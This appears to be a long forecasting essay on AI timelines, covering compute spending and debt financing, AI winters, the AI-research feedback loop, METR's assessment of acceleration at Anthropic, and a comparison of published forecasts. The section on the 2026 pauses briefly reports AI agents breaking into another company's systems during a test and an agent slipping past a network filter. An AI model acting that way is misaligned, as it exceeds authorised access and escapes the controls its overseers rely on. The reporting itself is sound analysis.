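Spending on AI infrastructure set another record in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion for the year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered some capacity late.

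These companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own operations. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four and Oracle was growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, so that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter, which it did. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion that quarter, down from plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

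If both trends continued, the companies would need outside funding for 28% of their capital spending one year after the crossover, 48% after two years and 62% after three. Bank of America estimates a smaller shortfall for 2027, $163 billion of the $1,163 billion in spending, or 14%, as quoted in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article reports that the five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

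Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without such a promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence for this is good for the next year or two but weaker for a downturn. Broadcom and Google, which guarantees some of the data centre rents, both profit from the AI boom, so a slump that stopped Anthropic's payments would also hurt them.

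AI companies' own revenue has grown faster than their lenders could have expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and Reuters reported in August that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion in September. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. OpenAI's longer-term projections, which Whitfill and colleagues used, also show growth slowing towards 2030.

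Financial analysts expect spending to level off rather than collapse. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives consensus forecasts of $777 billion for 2026 and $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If all of this money buys AI compute, each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, and no chips retire, the stock of compute roughly doubles in 2027 and grows about 1.5-fold in both 2029 and 2030. This slowdown would look like the physical limit in the first table, with no sudden drop in any year.

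The consensus is a poor guide to 2030, though, because analysts raised their forecast for 2026 alone from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). The companies' own plans also differ. Google's parent, Alphabet, said its spending will rise significantly in 2027, and its shares fell by more than 10% that evening (The Business Times, *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, 2026). Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029 (聯合新聞網, *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, 2026).

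Existing contracts would soften the effect of a sudden loss of investor confidence. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital spending for 2026, and Anthropic has leased its chips for five years. If investors lost confidence tomorrow, companies would cancel plans for 2029 before deliveries for 2027, so compute growth would probably fall over a year or two. A funding crisis would still slow growth much faster than a shortage of EUV machines would.

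### What the AI winters suggest

Funding for AI has collapsed twice before, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which then withdrew support from most university AI groups. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its AI grants at about the same time. Both governments began funding large AI programmes again in 1983. The second winter began in 1987, when cheap general-purpose workstations destroyed the market of roughly half a billion dollars a year for Lisp machines, computers built specially for AI programs. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and the field didn't recover until at least the early 1990s.

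These episodes suggest that a funding collapse can leave the people it affects with almost no funding, and lasts six to ten years. But two cases are too few to establish a typical length, and AI then depended on a few government agencies. Today it has paying customers, who would still provide some funding if investors left.

The comparison with the two past AI winters is less reassuring when compute is considered. Ordinary computers kept getting cheaper throughout both winters because the chip industry didn't depend on AI, so researchers came back to much better machines. AI spending now funds a large part of the most advanced chip production, so a new winter could slow the improvement of chips as well as purchases of them.

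A winter wouldn't destroy the chips already in place. If purchases stopped completely, the stock would shrink by only 2% after one year, 5% after two and 15% after three, given the earlier assumptions about five-year chip life and past growth. After four years the loss would reach 39%, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. Algorithms gain 1.6 orders of magnitude over those four years in the base example, so effective compute would keep rising. The density falls to zero only if compute shrinks faster than algorithms improve.

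A bankrupt company might not be able to run its chips, but someone else could. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over its lease or arrange the equipment's sale. Cheap second-hand compute would help researchers who still had funding.

### The pauses of 2026

Two AI companies paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

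In late September, after an agent in training slipped past a network filter, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. Less than eight weeks later, on 17 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of GPT-6.2 Astra on real work. So OpenAI was letting outsiders use a new top model again by then, though this doesn't show when training restarted.

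These pauses affected one company at a time, and chip deliveries continued. Even if every AI company had stopped all research for two weeks, every later date in a forecast would move by only two weeks. The pauses show that a halt can begin within days of an incident, but they are weak evidence of how long a government-ordered halt would last, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors and has a strong reason to resume. Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a well-designed pause if the United States sought one today. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown excludes such halts.

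A long halt could end with a burst of progress if it stopped training but not the construction of data centres. In the base example, such a halt lasting three years leaves developers with 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute than they had when it began, even if algorithms don't improve. When they start to use it, the chance that AI has arrived rises from 39% to 57% within the time it takes to train a model. A halt that also covered chip production would not end with this burst.

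### When the stop depends on the distance

Compute growth is more likely to stop if the milestone is far away, because AI then brings in less revenue, but alarming capabilities may also lead to a halt when the milestone is near. A forecaster who picks a stop date without considering how far away the milestone is will get the tail of the timeline distribution wrong.

Weak progress ends funding between construction projects, when funders decide whether to pay for the next one. Nesov's earlier post, *Slowdown After 2028*, says that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. A post from late 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, argues that the boom is probably a bubble, because AI has little practical value for businesses and earns no profit. Anthropic's revenue has since weakened the claim about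 practical value. But investors have become more sensitive to returns. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their autumn results, according to Finance.ua.

The table compares the earlier example, in which compute stops growing in year 4 only if the milestone is more than 8 orders of magnitude away, with an equally likely stop (28%) that does not depend on the distance. The last row describes a halt provoked by success. In half of all worlds, AI progress stops for ten years once developers come within one order of magnitude of the milestone.

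| When progress slows or stops | Chance by year 5 | Chance by year 10 | Not arrived by year 20 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 81% | 4% | 13.9 years |
| Compute stops, unrelated to distance | 48% | 76% | 8% | 18 years |
| Compute stops only if the milestone is far away | 50% | 72% | 18% | 29 years |
| Ten-year halt when the milestone is near | 25% | 40% | 12% | 21 years |

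If compute growth stops only in worlds where transformative AI is still far away, a wait longer than 20 years is more than twice as likely as it is when the stop is unrelated to how far away AI is, because all of the slow progress falls in the worlds with the furthest to go. A commenter on the bubble post adds a reason to expect even later dates. If much larger models still show no sign of becoming transformative, more scaling of the same kind is also less likely to succeed in later decades.

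The same row shows how much success can help if compute growth would otherwise certainly stop in year 4. Revenue keeps compute growing in the worlds where AI is nearer, which raises the chance of arrival by year 10 from 62% to 72%. The chance of a wait longer than 20 years stays at 18%, because the worlds where AI is far away don't get the extra revenue. Anthropic's growth in 2026 is some evidence that revenue can sustain compute growth, since lenders were financing data centres based on future revenue.

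A halt provoked by success mostly affects the early dates. It halves the chance of arrival by year 5 and moves the median to about 12 years, but leaves only 0.9% of the probability beyond year 40, compared with 0.5% if nothing stops. The pauses at OpenAI were small examples of such a halt, because they followed incidents that less capable agents couldn't have caused. If governments imposed a halt with no end date, the far tail would grow too, and it would include the scenarios in which AI had been closest to arriving.

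Investors and governments can't observe the distance directly, so actual funding depends on it less than in these examples. They will cut funding for some promising projects and keep funding some hopeless ones. In the weak-progress case, the chance of a wait longer than 20 years is therefore between 8% and 18%.

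## Could AI-run research bring arrival before a stop?

If AI takes over the research that makes software more efficient, growth in effective compute may not slow when compute stops growing. Better software makes AI better at research, which leads to further software improvements. If this feedback loop becomes strong before money or chips run out, AI could reach the milestone while compute is still growing, or soon afterwards. If the loop stays weak, the forecast still has a long tail.

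Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, study the loop with the amount of hardware held constant, starting when AI can do every task in AI research. Soon after that, they argue, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up at once. Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on how much each improvement increased the number or quality of automated researchers, and how much harder it made the next improvement to find.

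### When does the loop sustain itself?

Suppose software becomes twice as efficient, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling requires less than twice as much research as the last one, it takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If it requires more than twice as much, progress slows.

To find out which is true, Eth and Davidson compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the human workforce researching it. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a system of a given quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude from several fields that efficiency has probably grown faster than the workforce, which would make the loop strong enough to accelerate.

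Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which also covers research that AI has only partly automated. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input. It occurs when

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, as in Eth and Davidson. Multiplied together, the other two factors give the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% gain in efficiency. If the return is 1.2 but a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort, the product of all three factors is 0.6 and progress fizzles out.

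The table shows the earlier example, in which compute stops growing in year 4, for different values of this product, the strength of the loop. Algorithms are improving by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year at that point, and new ideas get harder to find at the rate β = 1.

| Strength of the loop | Gain from algorithms in the next ten years | Chance of arrival by year 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI doesn't help) | 1.0 orders of magnitude | 50% |
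| 0.6 | 1.7 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 3.3 | 68% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 72% |
| 1.1 | 11.0 | 92% |
| 1.2 | no limit after 5.4 years | about 100% |

A feedback loop well below the threshold hardly changes the forecast, but small differences in its strength matter a lot near the threshold. Whitfill and his colleagues cite a return to research at OpenAI of about 0.95, which is too close to the threshold of 1 to show whether a fully automated company would accelerate.

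In the last row, the formula makes efficiency infinite after 5.4 years, which is impossible. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that step's compute by 90%, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even cutting it to zero would only double efficiency, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude. A strength above 1 today therefore doesn't guarantee that AI will reach the milestone.

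### Limited experiments and slow training

Eth and Davidson examine two obstacles that could stop the loop even if its returns are high enough. The first is that a fixed supply of compute limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once. A company with a million automated researchers may have enough chips to test the ideas of only a few thousand. If labour can't substitute for compute at all, the loop's strength falls to zero. The evidence from AI companies is inconclusive and doesn't rule this out.

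They answer that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers can run last year's experiments with a third of the compute, the same chips can run three times as many. This doesn't help with ideas that need full-scale tests if companies use every efficiency gain to make their largest models more capable.

The second obstacle is that training a new generation of AI can take months. Automated researchers may find improvements within days, but they can't benefit from many of them until a company has trained a new model. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Suppose a run takes three months, each generation is four times as efficient as the last, and the company uses a factor of two from that gain to save time. The runs then take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, so any number of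 generations fits into six months. However, each generation then improves by a factor of two instead of four.

Training time therefore delays the loop but doesn't necessarily break it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August 2026, so that software improvements take effect only after training. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the change made very fast takeoffs less likely. The compute obstacle is more serious for a forecast that includes a stop, because the stop would hold the supply of experiments constant.

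### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. thezvi lists what Anthropic provided, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff.

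METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

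METR's estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three that finished training between July and October. The technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

METR contributed to another such document, the Claude Opus 5.5 system card of September 2026. In a preliminary evaluation, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and tested it on five tasks. It considered whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research and whether Opus 5.5 would. According to thezvi, the system card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The autumn investigation's central estimate is higher but compatible with that.

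METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and rarely contributes entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

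Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives the same answer.) Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given an under 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

Anthropic's employees reported much bigger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's pace.

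Even if the employees were right, there would be no contradiction. In the base example, algorithms supply 40% of progress, so without extra compute they would have to improve 2.75 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast. If the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of research labour (an invented figure), researchers would have to be 7.6 times as productive to achieve this. Doubling the pace of total progress would require them to be 12 times as productive.

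### How much of this can outsiders check?

The public has to take much of METR's argument on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say when its conclusions depended on the removed evidence, and it kept control of its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

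Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

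The redactions make METR's view of future bottlenecks much harder to assess than the factor of 1.9, which comes from benchmark scores that METR could discuss. METR saw no evidence of a limit on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. As thezvi notes, Anthropic also removed the analysis behind this finding.

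METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the acceleration, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true earlier pace was 20% higher than measured, the acceleration since October 2025 is 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

Other explanations don't involve a feedback loop. After the release of Claude Mythos, a model well ahead of the trend in coding, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the result might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or that it might have increased training compute by an unusual amount. The later models make a fluke less likely, and METR's data count against an unusual increase in compute. Catching up could still account for part of the change, because a company that starts behind can adopt methods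 that others have already found.

A new training method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models appeared well before October 2025, so they don't fully explain why Anthropic sped up afterwards.

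The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano raise a further objection, which Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's firmest finding rules out only training compute, so growth in staff or in compute for experiments could still be part of the explanation. The 80% share is therefore weaker evidence than the doubling itself.

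### Is a doubled pace enough?

METR estimated how fast Anthropic is moving, not whether acceleration will be self-sustaining. That depends on how much *more* each further improvement in AI will speed up research, compared with how much harder the research becomes.

Cunningham and colleagues attempted this second estimate in September 2026. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. A 9% gain corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.6, the second row of the table above.

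They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the gain per point has been increasing, so the loop could cross the threshold soon. METR's later estimate supports an increase, and Lifland and colleagues infer from it that each new point has recently added more to research productivity than earlier ones did. But Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout METR's investigation, so nobody has yet observed the loop running on a fixed supply of chips.

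The difference matters a great deal after a stop. If AI permanently doubles the pace of algorithmic research but the loop gets no stronger, algorithmic progress in the example starts at 0.8 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.4. But the gain over the next ten years is only 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.0 without the doubling.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers what happens if the acceleration compounds instead. A naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra didn't see the unredacted report, and the compounding is an assumption that METR's comparison of two periods can't establish.

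Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Its capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Crossing either threshold shows that AI greatly influences the pace of research, but a loop with a strength of 0.6 can also have that much influence.

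The loop could also be strong without bringing transformative AI much closer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad ones that produce economic value. Automated researchers could make rapid progress on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much slower progress on work that needs scarce data or human judgement. In that case, effective compute measured on coding tests would rise quickly, while progress towards a milestone such as automating all white-collar work would be slow. This gap would be hardest to see on well-specified tasks, which are the kind METR's index covers.

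### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, bases his doubts on how well AI does real work given to it by employees of AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at internal research tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

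Forecasts based on benchmarks are far higher. Each doubling of METR's 80% time horizon has come with a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so forecasters can estimate a new model's horizon from its score. Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the real horizon at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's extrapolated trend, so the gap is widening.

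Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, whereas a specialist who knows the code might finish up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, or about two doublings. Naam's stronger point is the slow growth, because a widening gap changes the trend instead of just delaying a forecast by a fixed number of doublings, as a constant gap would.

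The growth figures are also hard to interpret because employees choose which tasks to give to AI. As models improve, people may hand over messier work that they used to do themselves. The success rate on tasks of a given length could then stay flat while AI became much more useful. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks the same, but they leave out most of the messiness of real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

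Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. An AI that often fails on longer tasks can still double the pace of research if a person checks and corrects its work, and METR found that most of Anthropic's speed-up came from this kind of assistance. But research without people would require AI to complete long tasks reliably. The internal data therefore give little reason to doubt that the pace has doubled, and good reason to doubt that full automation must follow within months. However, these data come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

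### Extrapolating the uplift

The AI Futures Project has a simple way to estimate when assistance turns into automation. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the forecasters extrapolate the quantity (uplift − 1), which they assume grows exponentially:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)].

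In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave Kokotajlo's median estimates as a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in May 2028.

Each of the three numbers is a judgement. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo weighed two sources. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. For the doubling time, Anthropic's surveys showed an increase from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which is a doubling every two months, or about every 3.5 months after allowing for an unusually good model. He chose 5 months, partly because researchers he respects thought progress was slower. For the required uplift, he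 lowered the full AI Futures Model's figure of 32 to 20 because a company can also use AI for coding in less efficient ways that the model leaves out.

Another METR survey, from May 2026, provides a check. Its respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027 (METR, 2026). If the gain is the multiple minus one, the first two answers imply that it doubles every 6.9 months, and the last two imply every 20.5 months. The value of work isn't the same as coding speed, and METR has tentative reasons to think the answers are too high. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

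The table shows how the date changes with the inputs. Every row except the first is calculated here from the figures above, with the other inputs kept at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Inputs | Waiting time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians, from August 2026 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
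| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| METR survey, past growth, from March 2026 | 29 months | August 2028 |
| METR survey, expected growth, from March 2026 | 87 months | June 2033 |
| Anthropic's 12-fold self-reports, from October 2026 | 4 months | February 2027 |

The doubling time matters most. The required uplift matters least, since raising it by more than half adds only four months. Overstated answers inflate the present level, which is why the last row is so early, but they don't affect the doubling time if people always exaggerate the gain by the same factor.

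Most of these dates fall before the end of the decade, when Patel, Todd and Aschenbrenner expected compute growth to slow, but several fall after 2028, when Nesov expects the first shortage of chips. The formula doesn't include compute, so it would give the same dates even if chip deliveries stopped. It also predicts only when coding will be automated. If coding takes up half of research work and AI speeds up nothing else, a 20-fold coding uplift makes research only 1.9 times as fast. An Automated Coder is an important step towards a self-sustaining loop, but the loop also needs AI that can choose good experiments. Lifland and colleagues think an AI that can do this, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is likely in 2027.

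### How the loop divides the forecast

The last table adds the loop to the base example, in which compute stops growing in year 4. With a weak loop, algorithms still improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until the stop, after which the loop has a strength of 0.6, as in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. With a strong loop, the pace of algorithmic progress doubles every year, either from today or from year 2. These figures are invented and rest on the assumption that algorithmic progress counts fully towards the milestone.

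| Loop | Median | Chance by year 4 | By year 6 | By year 14 | By year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8.1 years | 39% | 46% | 56% | 67% |
| Strong from today | 2.8 years | 84% | 99% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Strong from year 2 | 4.0 years | 49% | 86% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Strong from year 2, but only while compute grows | 4.0 years | 49% | 58% | 63% | 67% |
| Even odds of weak and strong from today | 3.4 years | 61% | 73% | 78% | 84% |

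A loop that starts two years before the stop can't bring arrival forward by much in that time. If it can run on a fixed supply of chips, the short lead hardly matters, because the chance of arrival still reaches 86% two years after the stop. If it needs ever more compute for experiments, it fades when compute growth ends, and a third of the probability lies beyond year 50. The third and fourth rows are identical until year 4, so a forecaster can't distinguish the two kinds of loop from the pace of progress while compute is growing.

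A forecast that gives even odds to a weak loop and a strong one has two distinct parts. It puts 20% of the probability in the fourth year, 8% in the fifth and 3% in the sixth, then an average of 0.7% a year until year 14. The yearly probability falls this steeply because a strong loop would almost certainly have brought arrival by then, so what remains comes almost entirely from cases where the loop is weak and compute has stopped growing.

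## How do published forecasts treat the years after 2030?

Forecasters usually publish a few percentiles instead of a whole curve. If the median is near 2030, the next published figure may be decades later, so readers can't tell whether the forecaster expects a sudden drop in 2031 or a gentle decline. But the percentiles give the average hazard on each side of the median, and some forecasters explain what they expect to slow down.

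### The forecasts side by side

Two of the sources in the table are groups of forecasters. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, well over a thousand people have entered probability curves for each of two questions about general AI. The site's July 2026 question list gives the combined dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) in April and May 2026. It published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

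The August figures for Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Brendan Halstead come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Ord gave his forecast in his essay for Forethought, and Alexander gave his on Astral Codex Ten.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Condition | Treatment of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | As fast as technically feasible | Inputs grow more slowly in the model |
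| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | As fast as technically feasible | Same model, plus later dates by judgement |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | As fast as technically feasible | Same model, plus later dates by judgement |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | – | 2027 | – | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Mostly short extrapolations |
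| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | – | 35–65% before 2028 | – | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Mostly short extrapolations |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | 2126 | None stated | No separate allowance |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | (25% by 2027) | 2034 | (75% by 2045) | None stated | Compute shortage around 2028 as a reason for later dates |
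| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | – | August 2028 | – | None | Left to each forecaster |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | – | October 2032 | – | None | Left to each forecaster |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | – | 2050 | – | Arrival before 2100 | Left to each panellist |
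| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | – | 2047 | – | Arrival before 2100 | Left to each panellist |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI that learns on the job as well as a person | – | 2032 | – | None stated | Yearly chance falls steeply after 2030 |

The milestones differ so much that the order of the medians can mislead. Ord's forecast may well be earlier than Alexander's for comparable AI, even though Ord's median is 2038 and Alexander's is 2034. Ord's milestone is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong. That is closer than Alexander's milestone to the point at which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and Alexander gives only a 50% chance that this point will come less than ten years after his milestone.

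The November revision, which followed METR's report on Anthropic, barely covers the 2030s. Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used extend a recent trend by a year or two. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the November revision, extending the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose good experiments puts its arrival in July or September 2027, and extending self-reported productivity gains puts it in mid-2028. A slowdown that starts around 2030 can't affect either date. But the revision still leaves 35 to 65% of the probability for white-collar automation after the start of 2028, and for those cases the pace of progress in the 2030s matters a great deal.

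Patel argues for a steep fall after 2030 but hasn't drawn a curve that shows one. In the same essay, he reproduced an illustrative curve by Todd and wrote that it pretty much matched his own uncertainty. Ord uses that curve as an example of a broad timeline. Patel also revisited his forecast after METR's report, so his median is probably now earlier than 2032.

### What the percentiles imply about the hazard

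The next table converts the percentiles into average hazards. For Alexander, the periods run between his quartiles.

| Forecaster | Period before the median | Hazard per year | Period after the median | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January to November 2027 | 51% | November 2027 to April 2030 | 49% |
| Halstead | January 2027 to January 2029 | 25% | January 2029 to January 2050 | 7% |
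| Lifland | June 2027 to January 2030 | 20% | January 2030 to October 2070 | 4% |
| Ord | 2029 to 2038 | 6% | 2038 to 2126 | 2% |
| Alexander | 2027 to 2034 | 6% | 2034 to 2045 | 6% |

Kokotajlo's hazard hardly changes, and he has only 10% of his probability left by April 2030, so a slowdown in the 2030s would make little difference to his forecast. It would matter much more to Lifland's, because half of his probability lies after the start of 2030, and his average hazard from then on is only a fifth of what it was before.

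Ord's hazard also falls, but later than 2030. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance within five years. Combined with his percentiles, this implies a hazard of about 6% a year from 2029 to 2031 and slightly more from 2031 to 2038. The later decline is more consistent with uncertainty about how hard the problem is than with an expectation that money will run out at the end of the decade.

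Alexander's hazard is steady after 2027 but much higher before. If he meant the end of 2027, he put 25% on a period of two years at most, which is a hazard of at least 13% a year. It then drops to 6%, at about the time he expects the compute shortage. The drop may mean that he has a slowdown distribution, but it could also come from his uncertainty about whether AI-run research will take off or stall for lack of compute. A forecast that mixes those two cases also has a high hazard early and a lower one later. He attributes his probability after 2045 mainly to the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

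His numbers also don't fit well with his most likely scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2031. His quartiles imply a probability of at least 12% a year up to the end of 2027 and less than 4% a year from then until 2034, so his curve probably peaks before 2028.

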